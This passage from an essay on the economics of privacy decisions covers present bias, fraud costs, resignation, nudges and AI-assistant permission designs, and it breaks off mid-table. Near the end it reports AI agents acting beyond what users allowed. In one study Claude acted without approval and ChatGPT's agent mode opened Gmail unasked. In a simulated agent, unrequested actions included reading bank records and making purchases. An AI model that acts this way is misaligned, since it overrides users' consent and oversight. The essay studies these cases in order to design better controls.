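Victims also lost time. The 86% who had resolved their problems had spent 3.9 hours on average, and those who hadn't had spent 9.1 hours so far. The overall average was about 4.6 hours per victim, or 25 minutes a year per resident. If a resident values an hour at $30, the $9 adds the equivalent of 18 minutes, for a total of 43.

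The user with the inbox should count only the risk that sharing her password adds. If the limited connection would remove all of that added risk, its ten-minute setup is worthwhile over one year when sharing the password would raise her overall risk of identity theft by more than about 23% (10 is about 23% of 43). If she would otherwise leave the app with her password for three years, a rise of about 8% is enough.

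Present bias raises the one-year threshold from 23% to about 31% when β is 0.75, the average estimate for rewards other than money. She then does the setup only if the password would raise her risk by more than about 31%, so present bias changes her decision only if the true increase is between 23% and 31%.

These surveys can't establish the true figure. Only 21% of victims knew how the thief had obtained their information, so Harrell and Thompson could not have known how many thefts began with a password given to an app. Counting only misuse of e-mail and social media accounts would reduce the yearly loss to about $1 and three minutes, but that is probably too low, because a thief with an e-mail password can often get into other accounts.

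### Newer figures and who bears the loss

The result also depends on which losses count. According to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 20% of American adults experienced financial fraud or a scam in a year. Credit-card fraud was the most common, but cardholders rarely have to pay for it. Other fraud cost an estimated $100 billion, and consumers recovered $44 billion of that, leaving a loss of $56 billion, or roughly $200 per adult.

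By that figure, the ten-minute setup would be worthwhile even if the password raised the user's risk by less than 3%. But the total includes scams in which criminals persuade people to send money themselves, and a limited connection to an inbox does little to prevent those. The $9 figure is a closer measure of the risk she is deciding about, though it is several years old.

Fraud is also common in Britain. The UK government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* estimates that about 1 in 14 adults were victims in the year to September 2025. The Office for National Statistics survey for the year to June 2026 estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds in England and Wales, including 2.8 million involving bank and credit accounts.

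Most British victims of account fraud get their money back. In the Office for National Statistics survey for the year to March 2025, victims who lost money recovered all of it in 85% of bank and credit account frauds. The share was only 48% for consumer fraud, such as paying for goods that never arrive.

### What an average loss leaves out

A few victims lose far more than the average. In the British survey, victims lost less than £250 in 70% of the frauds that cost them money, but £10,000 or more in 1%. Even a modest loss can be serious for someone with little money. Among people with family incomes below $50,000 who lost money to fraud not involving credit cards, the Federal Reserve reports a median loss of $400 before any recovery. Four in ten people in that income group could not have covered a $100 emergency from savings alone. Someone in that position may reasonably spend more than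 ten minutes to avoid an expected loss of ten minutes, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

The calculation also leaves out distress. About 10% of American identity-theft victims said the experience was severely distressing, as did 20% of those who needed one to three months to resolve the problems.

Reimbursement rates may also make sharing a password look safer than it is, because they are averages over all victims, most of whom presumably had not given their login to an app. An American customer may have no right to a refund if their own agent overspends.

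Businesses bear much of the remaining cost and can pass it on through higher prices. Fraud surveys also miss people who never notice a theft, and they don't cover most other harms of disclosure, such as a higher insurance premium, a lost job or the exposure of a friend's secrets. A low expected loss from fraud can justify reusing a password on a recipe site and a film forum, but it can't show that letting a company read ten years of private letters is harmless.

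### Valuing privacy for itself

Some people would mind the company reading those letters even if it cost them nothing. The economist Gary Becker had distinguished this intrinsic value of privacy from its practical, or instrumental, value by 1980, and Lin set out to measure each. In Lin's model, a person shares a piece of data if

payment > intrinsic value of privacy + expected loss from how the firm uses the data

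Lin first asked members of an American survey panel about their income, children and plans to buy electronics, in what looked like ordinary market research. Participants learned only afterwards that they could share each answer with a smartwatch maker, which was fictitious. This order let Lin see the answers of people who then refused to share them. The final sample had 2,583 participants.

In one group, each shared answer, whatever it was, added one percentage point to the chance of winning a gift card, an increase worth 33 cents on average. The participants had never heard of the company and had little reason to expect further dealings with it, so Lin treats their reluctance to share as intrinsic. In another group, the reward depended on what the answers revealed. The company offered more to participants whose answers suggested they had high incomes and planned to buy a device, and less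 to everyone else.

| Answer | Shared without payment | Shared for payment in the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 70% |
| Income | 36% | 56% |
| Children | 29% | 53% |

Unpaid participants shared their gender more often than facts about their children. Effort can't explain this difference, since each box was equally easy to tick, though it may explain why they refused at all.

Lin estimates that the average participant's intrinsic value of privacy was between $0.14 and $2.37 per item, but the 5% who cared most about an item valued its privacy at $2.19 or more, and at $5.08 or more for some items. A company would have to pay up to $29.72 per person to get complete profiles from a representative group. These amounts are approximate because the payment was a lottery, which people who dislike gambling would have valued at less than 33 cents.

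The experiment partly supports the rational view. When Lin explained in plain language how the company would use the data, people's expectations broadly matched what they stood to gain or lose. A driver cannot make that calculation if her car maker sells her records without clearly telling her.

But the results suggest that people don't always have a bad reason for hiding something. Wealthier participants could gain by revealing their incomes, yet they tended to place a higher intrinsic value on privacy, so the people who refused to share could be the customers the company wanted.

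Intrinsic value also changes what present bias predicts. If the user with the inbox feels uneasy as she pastes in her password, β does not reduce that feeling, because it is immediate. The unease should deter her more than an equally large loss from fraud next year. Present bias therefore explains her choice better if she minds the eventual fraud than if she hates the thought of a company reading her mail.

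### Resignation

People can care a great deal about privacy and still see no point in refusing to share their data. In focus groups that Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick held for *"What Can I Really Do?"* (2016), young adults knew about the risks of social media but felt they had little control over what happened to their information. As Lünich and colleagues summarise the argument, when most of a person's friends are on a site, protecting their privacy seems like a lot of trouble and disclosure seems inevitable.

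Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with privacy policies full of jargon. In an earlier American survey they ran with Michael Hennessy, more than half of respondents said they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept having little.

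Indifference, resignation and present bias can each lead someone to skip the same ten-minute setup, as three invented users illustrate. The indifferent user expects harm worth only 3 minutes of her time. The resigned user expects harm worth 15 minutes, but thinks the setup would prevent only 3 minutes' worth of it. The present-biased user, with a β of 0.6, also expects 15 minutes' worth of harm, all of which the setup would prevent.

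| | Indifferent | Resigned | Present-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the setup today | No | No | No |
| Plans, a week ahead, to do it | No | No | Yes |
| Does it today if convinced it would prevent all the harm | No | Yes | No |

Researchers usually see only the first row. To separate the three explanations, they could ask people about their plans in advance, then give a random half convincing evidence that the protection works. If many more people in that half then set it up, resignation would be a better explanation than present bias. The evidence would have to change only their view of how well the protection works, because a message that also made the danger seem larger could persuade the other two users as well.

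Resignation can be reasonable. A person whose birth date is already in several stolen databases gains little by hiding it from one more shop. Resignation is much less reasonable for passwords. Even a company that knows everything about a user's shopping can't send e-mails in her name without her e-mail password, and if that password leaks, she can change it.

### When other people's data reveals yours

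Sometimes a person is right that refusing to share their data won't protect their privacy, because other people have already given away the information. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how such sharing can push the price of data towards zero even when people value their privacy highly.

The paper's simplest example has one platform and two users, here called Anna and Beth, who are so alike that data about either reveals almost everything about the other. The platform gains 1 from what it can learn about each user. Anna values her privacy at 0.5. The paper doesn't specify Beth's value, so suppose it is 3.

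1. Anna is willing to sell, because the platform can offer her more than 0.5.
2. Her data reveals almost everything about Beth, so Beth has hardly any privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for almost nothing.
3. Once Beth is selling, her data reveals Anna too, so Anna also has to accept a price close to zero.

The platform gains 2 in total, while Anna loses 0.5 and Beth loses 3, so the three together are 1.5 worse off than if nobody had sold. Each woman chose sensibly given what the other did. An economist who used the price to measure how much Beth values her privacy would conclude that she doesn't value it at all.

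If Beth's value were below 1, the sales would do more good than harm, although the platform would keep nearly all of the gain. The example also depends on the two women being almost identical, because if they were less alike, Beth would still have some private information to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the argument to many users with different links between them, and find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

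This result is theoretical, but real data often has the same structure. Relatives share DNA, and the Cambridge Analytica quiz collected data about users' friends. The argument applies less well to passwords, since Anna's password reveals nothing about Beth's, although anyone who has it can read the messages Beth has sent her.

### Staying because everyone else does

A user can also be stuck with a service because other people use it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if everyone else kept using it and then if other participating students at their university were also asked to stop. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants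 to deactivate together.

The researchers said they would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so students had no reason to exaggerate.

| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users' price for stopping while others carry on | $55 | $47 |
| Users' price for stopping while others are asked to stop too | $39 | $37 |
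| What users would pay for everyone to stop | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit the platform on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Among users who wished their platform could be switched off for everyone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users.

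On average, Instagram users would have paid to switch it off, but only 46% put a negative value on it. For TikTok, 60% of users would have paid for everyone to take a four-week break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted a temporary break without wanting TikTok gone for good. The users were college students, who live unusually close to the people whose posts they would miss, so the results may not apply to other users.

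Bursztyn and colleagues measured whether students stayed, but not what they disclosed. Anyone who stays keeps supplying data, however, so the trap can keep people disclosing even if they dislike both the service and what it collects. Present bias can't easily explain the main result. A student who knew that temptation made her overuse Instagram might pay to have her own account switched off, but about 90% of users wanted to keep theirs as long as others stayed.

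### Whose judgement counts as the person's interest

Stigler's approach treats a person's choices as the best evidence of what is good for her, so outsiders don't have to judge how she should live. But it doesn't settle the case of the user with the inbox, because her choice depends on when she makes it. A week ahead, she would sign up for a binding appointment to set up the limited connection, but at the keyboard she pastes in her password.

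Economists who measure welfare with β set to 1 think she should follow her plan. They argue that only the date has changed since she made it, while the ten minutes and the fraud are the same as before. On every earlier day she wanted to do the setup on Thursday, and on Friday she will probably wish she had. It seems odd to put what she wants on Thursday above what she wants on all the other days just because it is Thursday.

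The objection is that this sides with one self against another. The planner gives up nothing by assigning a chore to Thursday, while the woman at the keyboard has to do it. Her preference on the other days holds for more of the week, but she doesn't have to do the chore on those days. On Thursday she may also know things she didn't know when planning, such as how confusing the settings menu is. Giving extra weight to the present may be part of what she values, rather than an error in pursuing it.

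B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious standard in 2009. Roughly, one option is better for a person only if she would never choose the other when both were available. This avoids taking sides, but it can't determine which choice about the inbox is better for her, since she chooses differently on different days.

Endless postponement is a mistake by both the user's impatient preferences and her long-run ones. In the earlier example, putting off the ten-minute setup for a year exposed her to expected harm equivalent to 36.5 minutes. Even with β at 0.6, that harm feels like about 22 minutes to her on the first day, which is still more than the setup takes. She would have acted that day if she had known that the alternative was waiting a year. Her mistake was believing that she would do it tomorrow.

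This suggests asking what a person would choose if she were well informed. That standard works well for false promises and misunderstood permissions. By that standard, the notice that misled the personality quiz's users was wrong, and we can judge that without deciding how patient they should have been. But full information would not resolve the conflict between what she preferred on Thursday and what she preferred on the days before, since she already knew how large the risk was. The standard is also hard to apply under structural uncertainty, because some of the facts she would need don't exist yet.

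Collective cases are difficult for all these standards. A student may plan to stay on TikTok, choose to stay, and still stay even if she knew exactly what it does with her data, yet she would pay for everyone to leave, herself included. Judging her choices one at a time will not reveal what she is losing, because she cannot choose by herself for everyone to leave together.

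## Which warnings, delays and defaults change what people disclose

To get the user with the inbox to set up the limited connection, a designer could tell her more about the risk, interrupt her before she pastes in her password, let her commit in advance, or make the limited connection the default. Of these approaches, defaults have changed sharing for the most people. Most warnings have had small effects, and researchers have rarely followed people for more than a few weeks.

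### Telling people about the risk

In his 2004 paper, Acquisti argued that people deciding about privacy face three obstacles. They lack information, can't process all the information they have, and may act against their own judgement. Raising awareness deals mainly with the first. He thought better information and cheaper tools would help, but that the law also had to make companies liable and give them incentives.

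The user with the inbox skipped the ten-minute setup even though she expected harm worth 15 minutes, so a notice that only confirmed her estimate would change nothing. If it convinced her that the harm was really worth 20 minutes, that harm would feel like 12 with β at 0.6, and she would do the setup. Information can therefore overcome present bias, but only by making the danger seem considerably larger than she thought.

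Shortening a privacy notice doesn't seem to be enough to change what people disclose. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton ran a survey experiment to test simplified notices and a "warning label" that listed only the practices people would least expect. According to the abstract, posted on a blog run by the consumer group Public Citizen, these had little or no effect on what respondents understood or were willing to share.

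Messages about a danger that already affects the reader work slightly better. In *Encouraging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) told 1,386 people about a real data breach that had exposed one of their passwords. Everyone saw a recommendation to change that password. Some also saw a description of what criminals could do with it, some saw instructions for changing it, and some saw both.

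| Message added to the recommendation | Intended to change the password | Later said they had changed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Threat | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Both | 62.3% | 31.1% |

The share of people who said they had acted was 8.4 percentage points higher with both messages than with neither (p = 0.02). Even this result is uncertain, because the comparison was one of several and the four groups did not differ significantly when tested together (p = 0.15).

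The drop from intention to action is much larger than the effect of any message. It looks like present bias, but some people couldn't find the account, and others asked for a reset e-mail that never came. The breaches were five years old on average, and about three-quarters of those who knew they had an account called it unimportant. Not changing the password to such an account may be sensible if no other account uses it.

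People were also less likely to act on older breaches. Zou and colleagues suggest that people assume they are safe because nothing has gone wrong so far, although a thief can still use a password from an old breach.

Information worked better when it introduced people to a tool they could use. *Increasing Adoption of Tor Browser Using Informational and Planning Nudges* (Story, Smullen and colleagues, 2022) studied 537 people over several weeks. Tor Browser hides a person's browsing from advertisers and internet providers, but it slows down many websites. People who read about the threats and how Tor protects against them were 1.8 times as likely as a control group to use it, and the message still had an effect five weeks later.

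The researchers recruited people who already used some privacy tool and were "very interested" in preventing at least one threat. The control group learned only that Tor was "an alternative web browser", so the experiment compares people who knew what the tool was for with people who had little reason to try it. It shows that motivated people can act on useful information, but it doesn't show that a warning would motivate people who are indifferent to privacy.

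### How a short pause can weaken a notice

A notice can also lose its effect after someone reads it but before she discloses anything. Idris Adjerid and his co-authors tested this in *Sleights of privacy* (2013). In one experiment, people's willingness to disclose depended on whether a notice offered more or less protection than an earlier one, even when the actual risk was the same. A company could therefore make mediocre protection look good by showing something worse first.

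In another experiment, the researchers asked students personal questions after telling them who would see their answers. Students were more guarded when the audience included faculty. But a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions, or another small distraction, weakened this effect, even though the audience and the reward stayed the same.

The students probably stopped thinking about the audience during the pause, which fits Marreiros and colleagues' finding about dormant concern. Present bias can't explain why a pause would matter, because 15 seconds hardly changes how far away the harm is. On a real site, the gap between the privacy notice and a disclosure may be months.

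*Gone in 15 seconds* (2013), by Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte, concludes that simple framing or misdirection can easily weaken the effect of transparency, and that better privacy controls may even encourage riskier disclosure, as Brandimarte's earlier experiments had suggested. A law that requires a notice but lets the company decide when it appears and what surrounds it may therefore achieve very little.

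Some subtle effects on disclosure have not held up, however. Researchers had reported that a hard-to-read font changed how much people revealed, but *Is it the typeset or the type of statistics?* (2013) describes a failed attempt to repeat the result and suggests that the original finding may have come from the choice of statistical test.

### Showing the audience or holding the post

Showing a warning while someone is writing is one way to keep its effect from fading. After collecting stories of regretted Facebook posts, Wang, Leon and colleagues tried three changes to the posting process in a three-week pilot with 21 users. One showed users the audience for their post, another delayed publication by several seconds, and the third commented on the post's tone.

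According to a summary on the learning site 1cademy, some users cancelled posts or changed who could see them after the audience reminder. Users with the delay generally posted less often, and most liked having time to fix a typo or soften a remark. People disliked the comments on tone, and some wrote more negative posts to "fight back".

The researchers dropped the comments and tested the other two changes for six weeks with 28 users. They concluded that audience reminders could prevent unintended disclosures without burdening users much. Some users found the delay useful, and others found it annoying. Some thought the two changes helped them, while others found them unnecessary or intrusive.

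With 28 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on what people posted, and it can't show whether a reminder still works after a year. It is better evidence about how people react. In *Not all my friends are friends*, Ghosh (2021) ran a similar six-week study in which 35 Facebook users saw reminders about which groups of friends could view their location check-ins. The reminders helped close the gap between the audience users had in mind and the one they had allowed, a mismatch that was behind many of the regrets described earlier.

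A ten-second delay is probably too short to counter present bias. The user can still cancel when the countdown ends, but the pleasure of posting is immediate again by then, so the writer of the rant in the earlier example would still post it. If the site instead made her decide today whether to publish it tomorrow, she would value the relief at only 2.4, less than the 3.6 she gives the later harm, and would not post it. That delay would have to be long enough to make the reward feel distant, and few people would accept it for every post.

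### Reminders and promises

Commitment is the remedy most closely tied to present bias. In *A Promise Is A Promise*, Frik, Malkin and colleagues (2019) asked 734 people recruited online to imagine a message prompting them to improve their computer's security. Some could only accept or choose "Don't ask me again". Others could also ask for a reminder or pick a time to do the task. The table shows how many chose "Don't ask me again".

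| Task | Two choices only | Reminder also available | Scheduling also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install an update (Windows users) | 81% | 39% | 57% |
| Install an update (Mac users) | 60% | 15% | 34% |
| Turn on two-factor authentication (Windows users) | 70% | 33% | 29% |
| Turn on two-factor authentication (Mac users) | 64% | 34% | 58% |

The drop from 64% to 58% was not significant. A third task was setting up automatic backups. Scheduling had no clear effect on it, and reminders helped only Mac users. Some people doubted that they had anything worth backing up, and one thought the message looked like an advertisement. A more convenient time doesn't help someone who sees no point in the task or distrusts the request.

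These are stated intentions about an imaginary message, and people who refuse less often don't necessarily protect themselves. In most conditions, the extra option also reduced the share who said they would act immediately. Frik and colleagues consider scheduling more reliable than a reminder because, they argue, everyone who commits will eventually act. This is plausible for an update that the computer installs by itself, but a person has to turn on two-factor authentication herself, and she can change her mind when the time comes.

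Wanting to wait is also not a sign of present bias. In the update scenario, 83% of those who chose to delay said they did so because the timing was inconvenient. A perfectly patient person would also wait if restarting the computer meant losing 20 minutes of work in the afternoon but only two in the evening. About a third of those who chose to delay named a condition instead of a time, such as when they had finished with the computer for the day.

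In a later project, *Protect Me Tomorrow* (2024), Peer, Frik and colleagues ran online experiments with more than 3,000 people on changing a compromised password, and measured what people went on to do. Offering a delay considerably increased the share willing to change it eventually, and this time it did not reduce the share who changed it immediately. Most of those who promised to act later or asked for a reminder followed through, and more did so when reminded of their earlier commitment.

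This is the best evidence here that letting people wait can lead to action. It doesn't show that the promise itself overcame impatience, because people may only have needed a better moment or a prompt. In the beta-delta model, a promise helps only if breaking it is unpleasant. When the user with the inbox reaches her appointment to set up the limited connection, the setup feels as bad as losing ten minutes, and the harm it would prevent feels as bad as losing nine. She will cancel unless the embarrassment of cancelling would feel worse than losing one minute.

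Planning can help with obstacles as well as impatience. In the Tor study, some participants planned how to deal with problems such as very slow websites. Among people who had run into problems, those with such a plan were 2.6 times as likely to use Tor in the following week, but the researchers did not find a longer-term effect. Plans for remembering to use Tor had no clear effect. In his dissertation, Story (2021) reports that information and planning also increased people's use of Apple Pay, a mobile payment system.

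### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could use a device's advertising identifier to track its owner across other companies' apps and websites unless she had found the setting that limited this. Apple then required each app to ask permission first. The owner can allow or refuse tracking with one tap. If she does nothing, the app may not use the identifier.

Since then, advertising-analytics companies have mostly estimated that between a quarter and a half of users allow tracking. The estimates vary partly because some include only people who saw the prompt, while others also include people who had blocked all such requests in their settings. Meta told investors in early 2022 that it expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. None of the warnings or reminders described above has had nearly as large an effect, and this effect has lasted for years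 because the phone saves each answer.

Apple's change tested more than the effect of a default, because it also put the question in front of people who had never looked for the setting and used the word "track", which sounds unpleasant. The wording probably mattered a good deal. When Farronato and colleagues made refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, most people still accepted everything.

How much users gained is less clear. Konrad Kollnig and his co-authors at Oxford compared 1,759 apps before and after the change. Apps largely lost access to the advertising identifier, but they contained about as much tracking code as before, and some could still recognise a device in other ways. Users who refused may therefore have overestimated how much tracking they had stopped.

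There is some evidence of a practical benefit. Economists including Bo Bian and Michaela Pagel found that complaints of financial fraud fell in American neighbourhoods with more iPhone users after the change. A 10% larger share of iPhone users was associated with roughly 3% fewer complaints. The study compared places, so it can't show that refusing the prompt protected any particular person.

A strict default can also fail. Frik and colleagues cite a study in which a third of participants had turned off automatic updates, often after a bad experience with one. Even settings people chose themselves can stop suiting them. When researchers showed Facebook users five of their own old posts, 65.3% wanted to change who could see at least one. They wanted to widen the audience about as often as to narrow it, so making every old post private would have gone against many people's wishes.

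### When warnings become routine

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, even if the danger is unchanged. Psychologists call this habituation. A habituated person may dismiss a message before taking in what it is about, which is different from deciding that it is unimportant.

In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different consent screens to more than 80,000 users of a program for browsing anonymously. People were more likely to accept when the screen resembled a software licence agreement, and more than half of users responded within eight seconds, too quickly to read the text. Even these users, who had taken extra steps to protect their privacy, had apparently learned from years of licence agreements to click "accept" to continue.

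Anthony Vance and his co-authors (2018) used brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment to study how people respond to repeated security warnings. Attention and compliance declined as the warnings repeated. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. Frik and colleagues suspect that habituation also explains why Windows users dismissed more of their security messages than Mac users did, because Windows seems to show more messages. They did not test this explanation.

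People tend to stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, so short trials are a poor guide to how well permanent warnings work. A Facebook user who finds a reminder of who can see a post helpful in the second week may not notice it in the second year. In another trial, 23 Android users received messages about how often their apps had collected sensitive data. Nearly all of them reviewed their apps' permissions, and more than half restricted some, but the messages lasted only eight days. An AI agent that asks for approval before every step may also train its user to say yes out of habit.

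### Commitment or certainty

If present bias is the main problem, people who foresee it should want to commit in advance, and commitment should help them act. If uncertainty is the main problem, making the risk clearer or the decision easier to reverse should help more.

The security studies support uncertainty slightly more than present bias. In Frik and colleagues' first experiment, half of the people without automatic updates chose a reminder when offered one, while only 12.5% of a similar group agreed to have automatic updates switched on a week later. A reminder suits someone who is unsure because it leaves the decision open, but it also suits a naive person with present bias, who expects to do the task next week anyway.

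*Nudging folks towards stronger password choices* (Renaud and Zimmermann, 2019) reports that neither of two sets of visual prompts in a university's web application made passwords stronger. When the researchers let stronger passwords last longer before expiring and reminded users of this, people chose longer and stronger ones. The effort was immediate and the reward came months later, but the reward was certain, which the researchers think made the difference. However, a moderately present-biased person who hated changing passwords could have behaved the same way, and the reminder may also have contributed.

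Evidence that commitment helps is stronger for the temptation to use an app than for the temptation to disclose. In a six-week trial of 629 people (*The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, 2019), some were encouraged to set voluntary limits on their phone, Facebook and Instagram use. The limits reduced phone and Facebook use, and Facebook use was still lower a month later. Cofone could accept this result, because he allows that people may be tempted to use an app even if they aren't tempted to disclose.

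None of these experiments measured β or varied how easily people could undo a disclosure, so they don't test either theory directly. The success of Apple's prompt is consistent with both. When refusing takes one tap, present bias has almost no immediate effort to magnify, and someone who can't estimate the risk can refuse without working it out.

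## How to design an AI assistant for users who favour the present

In the beta-delta model, a person protects herself if the immediate effort, k, is less than βh, the weight she gives to the harm she would avoid. A designer who wants more people to protect themselves can reduce the effort, make the harm clear when they choose, or let them choose in advance, while the effort, like the harm, is still in the future.

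### Two minutes instead of ten

The user with the inbox would need ten minutes to set up the limited connection, while sharing her password carries an expected harm worth 15 minutes. With β at 0.6, that harm feels like 9 minutes, so she pastes in her password. If setup took two minutes, she would choose the limited connection, as would anyone who expects the same harm and has a β above about 0.13 (2 divided by 15). She would choose it even if she wrongly thought the risk was half as large, because the harm would still feel like 4.5 minutes. The designer therefore doesn't need to know exactly how impatient or optimistic she is.

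Explaining the harm more clearly is less dependable. She already estimates the harm correctly, so only an exaggerated warning would persuade her to complete a ten-minute setup. Honest information is more useful to people who underestimate the harm or don't know that a limited connection exists.

A week ahead, while she still plans to do the setup, she could also agree to a setting that makes the assistant refuse passwords. When she came to connect her inbox, she would have to either do the setup or leave the inbox unsorted.

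All this assumes that she can't put the setup off. Suppose the assistant accepts her password and reminds her every day to switch, and each day of delay adds harm worth 0.1 minutes, as in the earlier example. Switching today feels like 2 minutes of work, while switching tomorrow feels like 0.6 × 2.1, or about 1.3. If she is naive, she keeps postponing the switch, and would do it immediately only if it took less than nine seconds. The assistant should therefore require the limited connection before it starts work. Postponing the setup would then also postpone the sorted inbox, so being impatient would give her a reason to set up the safer connection now.

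### Logging in without giving the agent the password

An assistant could refuse any password that a user pastes into the chat, delete it from the conversation and open the screen where she can approve a limited connection. This inconveniences her little if the limited connection does what she wants. If no such connection exists, for example because her bank lets outside agents view accounts but not make payments, the assistant can't do the task for her.

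A vault, a separate program that stores passwords and fills them in, can help at sites that offer no limited connection. In October 2026, 1Password (2026), a company that sells a password manager, launched a version for AI agents. It works like this:

1. The agent reaches a sign-in page and uses a digital key to identify itself to 1Password.
2. The user sees which login the agent needs and why, and approves or refuses the request on her own device.
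3. If she approves, 1Password fills in the password or one-time code, then removes it once the website has accepted it.

The agent keeps working in the account without receiving the password. McNeal (2026) reported in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that the product would connect to agents including Muse and Grok Bot, with others to follow.

For users who already keep their passwords in the vault, approving a login may be quicker than finding and pasting a password. Everyone else has to choose a plan, install the program and move their passwords into it, which is the original problem again of effort now for safety later.

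The vault also protects the password better than it protects the account. A thief who breaks into the agent company's computers won't find the password there. But 1Password acknowledges that an agent may be able to see information and take actions once it has signed in. The agent can still read ten years of private messages, which a tightly limited connection would prevent. 1Password's launch material reports no trial results, so it isn't evidence that the product makes people share fewer passwords.

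*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reviews stricter designs that some researchers have proposed. In one, the user approves a standard description of a single operation, such as one payment. A separate custodian holds the login, checks the approval and carries out the operation itself, so the agent doesn't need the login. But the user has to approve each operation, whereas one approved login could have covered many.

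### Limits on time, actions and memory

A user who means to withdraw an agent's access next week may keep putting it off. If permissions expire, the access ends without her doing anything. Kim and Kim (2026) built a prototype with expiring permissions in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*. The user tells an authorisation service how much she trusts an agent, and the service creates a key for that agent. The key expires two hours after first use for a highly trusted agent, one hour after for a moderately trusted one and five minutes after for one she trusts little. She also chooses which data each agent may see on the website, and the website rejects requests for anything else.

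Kim and Kim tested whether the software worked but did not study how people used it. Short time limits suit a single task such as booking a flight, but an agent that sorts e-mail every day would need constant renewals, which the user might start approving automatically.

An assistant can also treat reading, changing and sending as separate permissions. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to open a document need not include permission to pass it on. In their example, an agent preparing a report from company records needs separate permissions to read the records, send them to an outside service for processing, show the draft to a second agent, and deliver the final version.

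People seem to like this kind of separation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the detailed questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other permissions. That preference makes sense if their main worry is that an agent will delete something, but it is less reassuring for privacy, because an agent's maker gets the data through what the agent reads. An agent that can read an inbox may also find the codes that other services send for resetting passwords, which could let it act on those accounts, so a good limit would hide those messages from it.

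Many assistants store facts about a user and reuse them in later tasks. If this memory is off by default, or the assistant deletes most of it after a few days, a dishonest outside tool has less to steal. But the user then has to retype her address and preferences, and because that effort is immediate, a present-biased user may soon turn memory on for everything. A designer could reduce the temptation by letting her save a detail such as her seat preference without saving the rest of the conversation.

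### Removing details that a task doesn't need

A flight-booking tool might ask for a passport number even for a domestic flight that doesn't require one. The assistant could leave it out of the request. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, found good reason not to rely on users to notice when data isn't needed. They asked 203 people in the United States to help train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant asked for something the task didn't need.

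Almost all participants (97%) shared at least one unnecessary item. They shared about 78% of the unnecessary items they had wrongly judged necessary, and about 38% of those they had correctly judged unnecessary. The researchers had already asked participants about privacy and warned them that the assistant or its tools might request too much, so people may be less careful in everyday use.

The participants also withheld details that tasks did require, such as a child's name, which they refused to share 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could sometimes use a made-up value instead, but they didn't test this or automatic removal on users. A made-up child's name might work on a shopping site but would cause trouble on a plane ticket. An assistant that removes details automatically will sometimes remove one the task needs, and a booking may then fail without the user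 knowing why.

### Why asking every time fails

Some designers leave these decisions to the user and have the agent ask before each action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most of the commercial agents often asked for approval when the researchers tried them in May and June 2026. The usual alternative was to let an AI model review the actions, which gave the user little explanation or control.

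ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, by contrast, operated a remote browser for which they could set no permissions, and it could open Gmail there without asking. Claude sometimes acted without asking even when its "Needs approval" setting was selected, for example to create a draft e-mail. Codex let users turn automatic review on or off, but only for all tools at once. These products change quickly, so some of these details may be out of date.

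Present bias helps explain why people stop reading frequent requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes ten requests, each taking ten seconds to read carefully. One of them is dangerous, and reading it would prevent an expected harm worth 150 seconds. If the user can't tell which one it is, reading any one request prevents harm worth 15 seconds on average. With β at 0.6, that feels like 9 seconds, less than the ten it takes to read the request, so she approves without reading. If the agent asked only about the dangerous request, the harm would feel like 90 seconds and she would read it. Asking less often can therefore protect her better, provided the designer can tell which requests are dangerous.

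Familiarity makes the problem worse. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. The researchers also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But one interviewee said they "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

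Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of e-mail and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

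One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Permission design | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Total time spent |
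|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action (34 people) | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
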